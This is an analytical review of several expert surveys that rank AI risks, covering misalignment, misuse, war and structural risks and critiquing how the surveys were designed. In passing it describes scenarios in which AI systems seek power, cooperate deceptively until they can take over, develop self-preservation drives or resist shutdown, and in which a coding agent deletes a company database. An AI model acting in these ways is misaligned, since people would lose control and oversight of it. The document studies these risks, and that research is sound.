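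Respondents' greatest worries varied more with their beliefs about AGI. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey neither defined the term nor gave a date. Existential risk or alignment was the greatest worry for 5% of those who agreed and 1% of those who disagreed. Hype showed the opposite pattern, at 2% and 10%. The difference on privacy, 5% against 2%, is harder to explain.

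Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The team called a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. It compared answers by five characteristics, and testing all 50 or so codes on each would produce about a dozen false alarms.

Doubts about AGI only partly explain why existential risk ranked low. Even among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, about 19 in 20 named something else as their greatest worry. Many may have expected AGI to be far off or easy to control, or worried more about problems that were already happening.

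### What the 3% figure shows

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and policy. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

They also object to asking researchers for probabilities, as AI Impacts does, because they think this treats people who build AI as if they had special knowledge of the future. They argue that a single number hides uncertainty, and sociologists of technology expect the people closest to a technology to be more uncertain than those one step removed. They also say that a question about extinction doesn't let researchers describe the risks in their own terms, and that AI Impacts is focused on existential risk.

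AI Impacts concedes that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and often unreliable, but gives two reasons for collecting them. First, even rough guesses can disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Second, governments have to guess about the future when they decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it, and AI Impacts would rather they use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

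The 3% figure and the AI Impacts estimates can both be right, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about deepfakes or layoffs. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 5%, but they gave their highest concern ratings to false information. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction.

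The two surveys also defined existential risk differently. AI Impacts included severe disempowerment along with extinction, while UCL's coders coded disempowerment separately (1.0%). UCL's codes included both causes, such as malicious use, and outcomes, such as existential risk. If a researcher most feared that terrorists would wipe out humanity with an AI-designed virus, but wrote only "terrorists using AI", the coders would have had no reason to record an existential risk. The 3.4% therefore leaves out some people whose greatest worry could end in existential catastrophe.

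Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with one reading of the AI Impacts results. If most researchers believed in a 5% chance of extinction and ranked their worries by expected deaths, far more than 3% should have named it. Perhaps most people don't choose their greatest worry by multiplying probability by deaths. Or some researchers may write 5% because a survey demands a number, without believing it firmly enough to worry, which would support O'Donovan and colleagues' distrust of such questions. AI Impacts doubts that respondents who write 5% mean a tiny fraction of a percent, since someone who wanted a very small whole number would write 0 or 1. That is a fair point, but a researcher can mean 5% and still have little confidence in the estimate. Asking the same researchers both questions, and having them explain their answers, would help show which explanation is right.

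## A Delphi panel comparing 24 AI risks

In late 2025, researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech asked a panel of 272 specialists to estimate how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause various levels of harm, and to pick the risks that concerned them most. The specialists could also explain their answers in writing. In June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues reported the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

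The four risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, competition between AI developers, and concentration of power, and their averages were almost the same. Misalignment was outside the top five, yet the panel gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Estimates were this high partly because a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

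### Who took part

The team directly invited people from a database it had built of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts. It also asked participants to nominate colleagues, let people nominate themselves on a public form, and advertised through professional networks. It could track responses only for the direct invitations and the nominated colleagues. Of these 826 people, 163 (20%) completed the survey, so roughly four in ten panellists apparently came through the public form or the advertising, for which there is no response rate.

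Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. All but three had the work experience. Among those who named their employer, 45% worked at universities, and only nine people worked at a company developing the most advanced AI. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the results.

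The panellists were eligible because they worked on AI risk, whereas the AI Impacts surveys polled machine-learning researchers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such a panel may be more worried about AI than experts in general.

### Dividing 100 points among five levels of harm

The 24 risks are categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. Three of them cover misuse: weapons and cyberattacks, disinformation and surveillance, and fraud. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers misalignment. Lack of capability or robustness is the closest category to accidents. Competitive dynamics, governance failure and power centralization are structural risks. Others, such as loss of privacy and environmental harm, are harms that could have several causes.

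Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

According to MIT FutureTech, the team asked experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, based on how likely each level was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

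| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None or minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
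| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level that applied.

The experts divided the points twice, once for each scenario. In the business-as-usual scenario, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the pragmatic-mitigations scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The team kept that description short because it thought a specific budget or policy would steer the answers. It accepts that experts may have imagined different policies.

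The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, experts saw charts of the panel's answers, one another's anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. Each new survey form already contained the expert's earlier answers, so ratings stayed the same unless the expert changed them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

### The highest-rated risks

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, plus misalignment. Each figure is an average across the experts who rated that risk, and the intervals are for the business-as-usual scenario.

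| Risk | Experts | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Same, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
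| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | 125 | 3.44 or less | about 17% | – | 9% |

The 17% for misalignment is the sum of two rounded figures that Saeri and colleagues report, the 9% with mitigations and the 8-percentage-point reduction from them.

The five top-ranked risks have nearly the same mean severity. The first and fifth differ by 0.05, equivalent to the average expert moving five points out of 100 from "severe" to "substantial".

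The probabilities of catastrophe differ more, but their intervals are wide. Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the experts' answers to see how much the average varies. The interval for dangerous capabilities overlaps all the others, though two averages can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap a little. A rough calculation, which treats the raters of each risk as separate groups, puts dangerous capabilities 8.7 percentage points above false information, give or take 6.6, so that difference is probably real. It puts weapons and cyberattacks 8.2 points above false information, give or take 7.7. That range barely excludes zero, and with ten pairs to compare, one such result could easily be chance.

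The order of the top four risks is unresolved. For example, dangerous capabilities lead competitive dynamics by 4.9 points, but the margin of error is 6.8. The intervals show only how much the average would change with other experts of the same kind, so they don't account for the possibility that the whole panel is wrong. They may also be too narrow, because bootstrapping treats the answers as independent, and these experts had been reading one another's answers for two months.

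### Two very different futures with the same score

Expected severity is the average level of harm, weighted by probability. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page of charts from the study, gives the example of an expert who assigns a 20% probability to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic, for a score of 2.55.

If an expert is certain that a risk will do substantial harm, her score is 1 × 3 = 3.0. If another expert thinks the harm will be either negligible or catastrophic, with an even chance of each, his score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5, which is also 3.0. But if the harm is physical, she expects at most 99 deaths, while he expects at least 500,000 on average, because he sees an even chance of more than a million.

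The scores match because each step up the scale adds only one point, while the harm grows much faster. Financial losses rise about a hundredfold at each step, and one step takes the number of deaths from 99 to a million. A small chance of disaster therefore adds little to a risk's mean severity, so ranking risks by mean severity is not the same as ranking them by expected deaths or losses.

This matters most for misalignment, which has a higher probability of catastrophe than false information (about 17% against 12.8%) but no higher mean severity. The panel must therefore have expected misalignment to do less harm when it does not cause a catastrophe. Across the four severity levels other than catastrophic, false information averages 3.2 and misalignment at most about 3.1.

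This is partly because the scale defined "negligible" harm as losses of less than $10,000 over five years. One expert pointed out that a single lawyer could cause that much damage by filing a brief with cases invented by a chatbot. Few people could put many points on "negligible" for a harm that is already so common. It was easier to do so for misalignment, and some panellists doubted that AI systems can have goals of their own at all. Misalignment is closer to the second invented expert's answer, a pattern that ranks lower by mean severity than it would by probability of catastrophe.

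Lack of robustness and multi-agent risks were also outside the top five. Multi-agent risks come from AI systems interacting, for instance by colluding or passing errors along a chain. The averages are so close together that ranking outside the top five may not mean much. With mitigations, the panel gave each of these two risks a 5–10% chance of catastrophe, the same range as for misalignment and most of the list.

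### What the same experts were most concerned about

The team also asked the experts which three risks concerned them most over the next five years. For this question, every expert chose from the full list, whatever their field.

| Risk | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality (people no longer agreeing on basic facts) | 21.6% |
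| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

If participants had picked three of the 24 risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each one, so even the top-ranked risks were far from a shared priority. Weapons and concentrated power ranked high for both concern and severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern. Overreliance on AI had the largest known gap, ranking eighth for concern and twentieth for severity.

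In the UCL survey, few researchers named existential risk, although many in another survey gave extinction a 5% chance. The Delphi study found a similar mismatch within a single group of experts, whose concerns did not follow their own estimates of harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have seemed more salient to them, or that experts cared about things the severity scale did not fully capture. For example, the scale's ten kinds of harm did not include people ceasing to think for themselves.

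The comparison is not perfect, because only people who knew the subject rated a risk's severity, while everyone rated their concern. The 111 experts who rated the severity of overreliance may have scored it low, while the rest of the panel worried about it more.

### Misuse against misalignment

The top-ranked risk, "dangerous capabilities", combines misuse, misalignment and accidents. It covers any AI system with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception, designing weapons or hacking. Under MIT's definition, the harm may come from "malicious human actors, misaligned AI systems, or failure in the AI system". Its first place therefore doesn't show that the experts ranked misalignment highest, even though MIT lists it under AI system safety, next to "AI pursuing its own goals".

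Two experts can give the same rating and still disagree about which source of risk matters more. Suppose both give dangerous capabilities a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. One attributes 15 percentage points to terrorists and 5 to systems that escape control, and the other does the reverse.

Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could come about through misuse, misalignment or accident. They concede that the two categories overlap, and that an AI helping to make a biological weapon plausibly fits both. The experts' comments show the same overlap. One panellist's example of harm from dangerous capabilities was AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which are weapons that people use on purpose. Another warned of "catastrophic misuse".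 The dangerous capabilities category also overlaps with misalignment, whose definition includes systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power.

A better comparison is weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) against misalignment (about 17%). Misuse ranks higher, as it did in the surveys of AI researchers, but the interval for weapons runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the difference could be due to chance. The two figures also come from partly different groups, since 84 experts rated weapons and 125 rated misalignment. Specialists may be especially worried about their own subject, as Saeri and colleagues note. A fairer test would use only the experts who rated both, which is possible because the team has published its data.

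Even then, the experts may have had different events in mind. One expected that by 2030 AI systems could do engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, which would let a misaligned system mount a sustained cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Another counted a coding assistant that deletes a company's database while trying to finish a task, which others would call an accident. A third expected many small misalignments in narrow systems that run power grids or maximise profit, and thought a single superintelligence was unlikely so soon.

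The structural categories raise another problem because they describe causes of the other risks. If a developer rushes out an unsafe system to beat a rival and the system then sabotages a power grid, the harm could count under competitive dynamics, misalignment, dangerous capabilities or governance failure. One expert updated the ratings for competitive dynamics after deciding that severe harms often trace back to cutting corners under competition. Another rated lack of transparency low, reasoning that its bad effects belonged under the risks it leads to. If everyone had followed the first expert's method, the structural risks would have scored higher.

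### What counted as a catastrophe

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. The study counted any one of several outcomes as a catastrophe, including mass death, losses of $100 billion, a power failure across several countries, and the collapse of privacy or democracy around the world. The estimates therefore shouldn't be read as forecasts of mass death alone.

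The threshold of a million deaths is far more serious than the threshold of $100 billion in losses. Treating them as equal values a life at $100,000, much less than rich countries usually assume when deciding how much to spend on safety. Ordinary economic change could also reach the financial threshold. One panellist calculated that the loss would reach the catastrophic level if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, and added that this could happen in a future that was good for society overall.

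Others thought the threshold had already been passed. One wrote that AI-assisted scams cost more than $20 billion a year, which makes $100 billion over five years. Another said much the same of cyberattacks. Experts who added up losses this way could put nearly all their points on "catastrophic", while those who imagined a single disaster might put almost none there. The panel's averages mix the two readings, and we can't tell from them alone how many experts took each. The 12.8% average for false information, for example, is very close to the result if nine of the 71 raters were certain of catastrophe and the other 62 ruled it out. The real answers were surely less extreme, but Saeri and colleagues say experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe.

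The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after six people tried out the survey, because some risks were already causing more damage than that each year. The change left a gap in the scale, since "severe" still ended at $10 billion, and at least one panellist asked where a loss of $50 billion or so should go. The anchors for different harms don't match well either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

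These results reveal little about extinction, because the top category covers everything from a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, to extinction. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. They also say that their panel's figures are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting websites. That standard is loose, since 2% and 20% would count as agreement, and the question they cite concerned 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

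The individual probabilities cannot be combined into a total risk, and Saeri and colleagues warn against trying, because they never asked the panel for the joint probability. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If the risks tended to happen together, the chance could be close to the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The categories overlap so much that the panel's beliefs probably imply a total well below 85%.

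They are less careful about what a 10% chance implies. In one place they call 10% a descriptive reference level and describe the ratings as beliefs that nobody has checked against real frequencies. Elsewhere they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, and cite guidelines for dam safety. Engineers can estimate how often dams fail from past failures, but the panel had no such record for most of its catastrophes. A government might still reasonably act on the experts' estimates, but it shouldn't treat them as measurements.

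### How mitigations changed the order

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but changed the order of the risks more than that narrow range suggests. Only five risks kept a probability of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralization (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, behind misalignment at 9%.

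Saeri and colleagues suggest that the high-rated risks may have fallen furthest because experts think them easier to reduce, because work on them has already begun, or because they had more room to fall. Room to fall doesn't explain why competitive dynamics lost 58% of its probability while dangerous capabilities and weapons, which started higher, lost about 44%. Perhaps the experts thought that a little coordination between companies would greatly reduce the risk. One suggested that developers could insure one another through a shared company, which would give each of them a reason to police the others. Or perhaps many assumed that serious mitigation by governments would include stopping the race, in which case the scenario removed most of the risk by definition.

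Environmental harm is the most surprising of the five. Only 34 people rated it, the fewest for any risk, so a few very worried experts could have raised its average a lot. Unlike the other four, it is a side effect of simply running AI systems. Cost-effective measures could make data centres more efficient, but demand may grow faster than efficiency.

The statement that all 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe also needs a qualification for one of them, AI welfare, which is the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer. The severity scale did not cover such harm, and the experts interpreted the question so differently that Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts.

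### Movement between rounds and differences within the panel

A Delphi study can show whether experts persuade one another, but the paper does not compare severity ratings between rounds, so it is unclear how much the discussion changed the ranking. The comments show that some experts revised their ratings after reading others' arguments, while others stood by their earlier judgments.

Saeri and colleagues set a standard for consensus on which actors are most vulnerable to each risk and which are most responsible for addressing it. They set none for severity because they wanted to keep each expert's spread of probabilities. The severity ranking therefore averages the estimates of experts who still disagreed after three rounds.

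The paper also doesn't break the severity ratings down by region, employer or profession. Such a breakdown would help show whether technical researchers and policy specialists rank misuse and misalignment differently. It would be especially useful to know whether specialists in misalignment worry about it more than the rest of the panel, but the design rules out that comparison because people who claimed no knowledge of misalignment never rated its severity.

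## Safety researchers dividing probability among scenarios

The surveys described so far polled machine-learning researchers or mixed panels of specialists. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) polled only people who work on AI safety or governance. They asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. None of the five scenarios was clearly ahead, but the three that involve misaligned AI together received about half of the probability, compared with about a quarter for war and misuse.

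The answers date from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released. Nobody appears to have asked safety researchers the same question since.

### The five scenarios

The team sent the survey to 135 researchers. Most worked at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about misaligned AI, or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Seventy-five (56%) replied, a far higher rate than in the surveys of machine-learning researchers. Nonresponse is therefore a smaller problem than the choice to invite only a group already worried about AI.

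The "Superintelligence" scenario is named after a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future contains very little that people value.

Two scenarios come from "What failure looks like", an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems cooperate while that keeps them running but fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.

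In the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (Alexander, 2021) gives the example of a robot police officer that is told to reduce the crime rate and does so by making crimes harder to report. As these systems take over more of society, the statistics look good while people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.

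In the war scenario, people fight a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without AI, and they do the damage themselves, with nuclear or other weapons. For example, a country might strike first because it fears that military AI will soon give a rival a decisive lead. The misuse scenario covers any other deliberate use of AI that ends in existential catastrophe, such as terrorists inventing a superweapon or a dictatorship using AI to crush dissent forever.

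The list has no scenario for accidents, so a researcher who expected a system with no conflicting goal to make a catastrophic error had to put that probability under "other".

### Similar averages, different opinions

Clarke and colleagues give only a range for some of the figures, and the table shows the range in those cases.

| Scenario | Risk source | Median share | Mean share |
|---|---|---|---|
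| "Superintelligence" | Misalignment | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| Influence-seeking AI systems | Misalignment | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| AI systems with easy-to-measure goals | Misalignment | 10–12.5% | 18% |
| War | Structural risk | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Misuse | Misuse | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other | – | 20% | 25% |

The means are higher than the medians because a few people gave very high answers. For every scenario, at least one researcher put the probability at 70% or more.

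Most researchers thought some scenarios were less likely than others, but they disagreed about which ones, so the averages were similar. Clarke and colleagues report that 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, 64% gave 10% or less to at least three, and about half gave 5% or less to at least two.

The answers for "Superintelligence" differed from the mean of 16% by an average of 13 percentage points. If the researchers had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average difference would have been about 28 points, so the actual disagreement was almost half as large as in that extreme case.

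The researchers were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). Someone who gives a scenario 50% might still lower it to 20% after another week of thought.

Since their first year in the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence", though this figure doesn't show by how much. They may still have been as worried about misalignment as before. Almost all the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and two of them, both Christiano's, also involve misalignment. A researcher who once gave "Superintelligence" 80% might have moved half of that to Christiano's scenarios without changing her total for misalignment. Clarke and colleagues add that some respondents may have come to expect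 another catastrophe to happen first.

### Why misalignment leads only as a group

When the team added up each researcher's shares for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50% and the mean was 49%. War and misuse together averaged about 26%, and "other" 25%.

The totals can't be worked out by adding the averages in the table. War and misuse each averaged at least 15%, which would add up to about 30%, but their reported total is 26%. This is probably because the team asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each average comes from a somewhat different set of people. This rule may also have raised some averages if researchers spend more time thinking about the scenarios they find likely.

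A group of scenarios can rank highest even if no single scenario in it does, because people who agree on the group may favour different scenarios within it. For example, three researchers might each give 45% to a different misalignment scenario, 5% to each of the other two, and 15% each to war, misuse and "other". The median for every misalignment scenario would be 5%, below the 15% for war or misuse, even though all three researchers put misalignment at 55% in total. Something similar seems to have happened in the survey, where the medians for the three misalignment scenarios add up to 37.5% at most, but the median total was 50%.

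When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some of the scenarios. The researchers therefore did not divide neatly into a misalignment camp and a misuse camp.

Misalignment also leads because three of the five named scenarios are misalignment scenarios. Each averaged about 17%, barely more than war or misuse. Adding their probabilities is valid because the scenarios are separate, but respondents who spread their points evenly over the six options would also have given misalignment half the total.

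The grouping is open to dispute. The scenario with easy-to-measure goals could be counted as a structural risk, since it involves a gradual loss of control with no single culprit, and competition could push companies and governments to rely on such systems. That would lower misalignment's share to about a third, roughly level with structural risk. But at least a few of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the true share for misalignment as Clarke and colleagues grouped it was probably above half.

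Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not rank higher. He argues that even if the more speculative stories about AI are right, people could destroy themselves using AI before any of those stories come true. That is a reasonable argument about which dangers will arrive first, but respondents were judging only catastrophes that end humanity or permanently cripple it. Most wars and terrorist attacks, even very bad ones, leave survivors who can rebuild, while a permanent takeover by hostile AI systems is an existential catastrophe almost by definition.

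Alexander, who had seen the unpublished full paper, reports a slight difference between professions. People in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and people in technical work more to misalignment. He puts the difference at roughly 10% against 15%, but says the graphs were hard to read. Either each group knows its own subject best or people choose the field that already worries them. Either way, inviting more policy researchers would have moved the averages somewhat towards war and misuse.

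### Flaws in the question

Clarke and colleagues say they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. One problem is that the scenarios overlap. Two descriptions include a rule against double counting. Misuse excludes wars that would not have happened without AI, and the scenario with easy-to-measure goals excludes cases in which one of the other two misalignment scenarios occurs. But no rule covers a terrorist who builds an AI system to destroy humanity. The system's goals are hostile, as the "Superintelligence" description requires, and a person has misused AI. Two researchers with the same expectations could therefore give different answers, one counting this case as misalignment and the other as misuse.

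The team also regrets the name "Superintelligence", because Bostrom's book describes many scenarios. Some respondents may have answered for the whole book.

The definition of the catastrophe caused a less obvious problem. It covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, so failing to use AI well also counted. If nobody builds advanced AI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroys civilisation, the war is a catastrophe "due to AI" if a well-designed AI system would have prevented it. The team meant to include such cases but admitted that the instructions should have said so clearly.

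Such a catastrophe fits none of the five scenarios, since even the war scenario requires that developments in AI made the catastrophe possible. Respondents who read the definition literally should have put these cases under "other", and those who didn't would have left them out. Part of the 25% for "other" may therefore reflect missed opportunities rather than unknown ways AI could do harm.

A reader of the survey tried to turn the shares into research priorities by matching each scenario with a field. He calculated that work on cooperation was only about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this calculation, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlap, and a single intervention can reduce several risks. Better cooperation between governments, for example, would probably make both war and catastrophic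 misalignment less likely.

### From shares to probabilities

The team asked separately how likely the researchers thought a catastrophe was, which the shares don't show. According to Alexander, the median answer was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. A researcher at the median who attributed half of that 10% to misalignment would put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at about 5%.

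With such a wide range, the average share can be misleading. If one researcher puts the total risk at 1% and attributes 20% of it to misalignment, and another puts it at 50% and attributes 80% of it to misalignment, their average share for misalignment is 50%. But their average probability of a misalignment catastrophe is 20.1%, out of an average total of 25.5%, so misalignment makes up 79% of their combined risk. The published results don't show whether the more pessimistic respondents gave misalignment a larger share. If they did, the 49% average understates misalignment's lead over the other scenarios.

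Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, asked directly for probabilities. In May 2021 he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations, or had recently left OpenAI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been

- because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research, and
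- because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

Forty-four people replied, about 38%. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means about 30% and 40%.

Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what people intended comes close to asking for the probability of a misalignment catastrophe. He didn't ask about misuse or war, so his survey can't show whether respondents ranked misalignment above them. His results are also hard to reconcile with those of Clarke and colleagues. His median for misalignment alone was 30%, while theirs for all causes together, including misalignment, was 10%.

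Differences between the samples may explain some of this. Bensinger works at MIRI, where views on AI risk are unusually pessimistic, and he warns that respondents may have wanted to please him. About 15% of the people he invited also worked at MIRI, though they don't seem to have replied at a much higher rate than others.

The wording probably also mattered. "Drastically less valuable than it could have been" can describe a wonderful future that falls short of a still better one, and one respondent reported trying to compromise between that reading and one that meant a destroyed world. Another, who answered 50%, pointed out that AI systems could fail to do what people want because they are too weak, and that humanity might then miss a much better future. On a narrower reading, this person's answer was about 15%. As in the 2020 survey, a definition broad enough to include poor use of AI raised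 the estimate by counting outcomes that respondents would not normally call catastrophes.

The comments also show how much misalignment can depend on structural causes. One person put the risk at 26% from too little safety research and 66% from AI systems not doing what people intended, partly because the company building a system might misapply or ignore a solution to the alignment problem that researchers had found. Competition could also lead to disaster if safe systems turned out to be less capable. Some of Clarke and colleagues' respondents may have had such cases in mind when they imagined a misaligned AI taking over, and a different survey could have recorded them as structural risks.

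Even people inside the field can misjudge its opinions. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% for a catastrophe caused by unsolved technical safety problems. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who replied and gave their affiliation, 11 (58%) gave a probability above 10%.

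### Rating likelihood and impact separately

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked experts to rate 47 possible developments in AI, separately for likelihood and for impact on society and security. They approached AI safety teams, machine-learning researchers and risk analysts, including some in defence and intelligence, and also advertised on AI alignment forums. Seventy-nine people rated likelihood, but only 42 rated impact, which many found hard to judge.

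The table shows the average scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100, for the developments closest to the four risk sources.

| Development | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Countries race to build military AI | 67 | 86 |
| AI systems seek power and resources | 65 | 84 |
| Misuse is the dominant risk | 62 | 71 |
| Giving AI systems the right goals remains unsolved | 74 | 70 |
| Failures are the dominant risk | 74 | 68 |
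| Structural risk is the dominant risk | 61 | 58 |

Kilian and colleagues asked whether the dominant risk was misuse, failures or structural risk. Failures ranked first for likelihood and misuse for impact, although a gap of three points among 42 people could easily be chance.

The scores show how plausible respondents found each future on its own. They are not shares of a total, since the three likelihoods add up to 197 even though only one risk can be dominant. One can't convert them into the conditional probabilities Clarke and colleagues asked for.

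The definitions make it even harder to compare misuse with misalignment. "Failures" covers breakdowns in infrastructure as well as systems with the wrong goals, so it combines accidents and misalignment. The misuse option applies to a future in which alignment is under control, so someone who expected a lot of misuse but doubted that anyone would solve alignment should have rated that option unlikely.

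How structural risk ranks depends heavily on how it is described. The general category scored lowest of the three on both measures, but an arms race between countries, which is also a structural risk, had the second-highest impact of all 47 developments, behind only a very fast jump to superhuman AI. Respondents may have found "subtle changes to the functioning of society", part of the general category's description, less alarming than a race that makes war more likely. Misalignment also ranks either first or in the middle of the risk sources for impact, depending on whether power-seeking or wrong goals represents it and whether the arms race is counted.

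### Surveys since 2021

Later studies of safety researchers help explain their views, but none gives a new ranking to compare with the one from 2020. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on what lies behind their estimates of P(doom), slang for a person's probability of existential catastrophe from AI. The answers must date from between June 2024 and early 2025, because one of the texts he gave respondents to read came out in June 2024. Most respondents were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

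| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AI systems off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI systems | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

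The three groups hardly differed on whether advanced AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. They differed much more on whether people could switch such a system off, and on whether AGI is close enough to matter. If this pattern is real, safety researchers rank misalignment higher than other AI researchers do mainly because they expect advanced AI to arrive sooner and be harder to stop. The sample is tiny, though. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions.

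Field stresses that many experts don't know the arguments. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all benefit from preserving themselves and gaining resources. People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement.

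Field's evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about it, rather than the other way round. Field had respondents read a short text about AI, which in most cases warned of its dangers, and their opinions barely changed. A few pages may be too little to persuade anyone, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would worry more if they knew the arguments.

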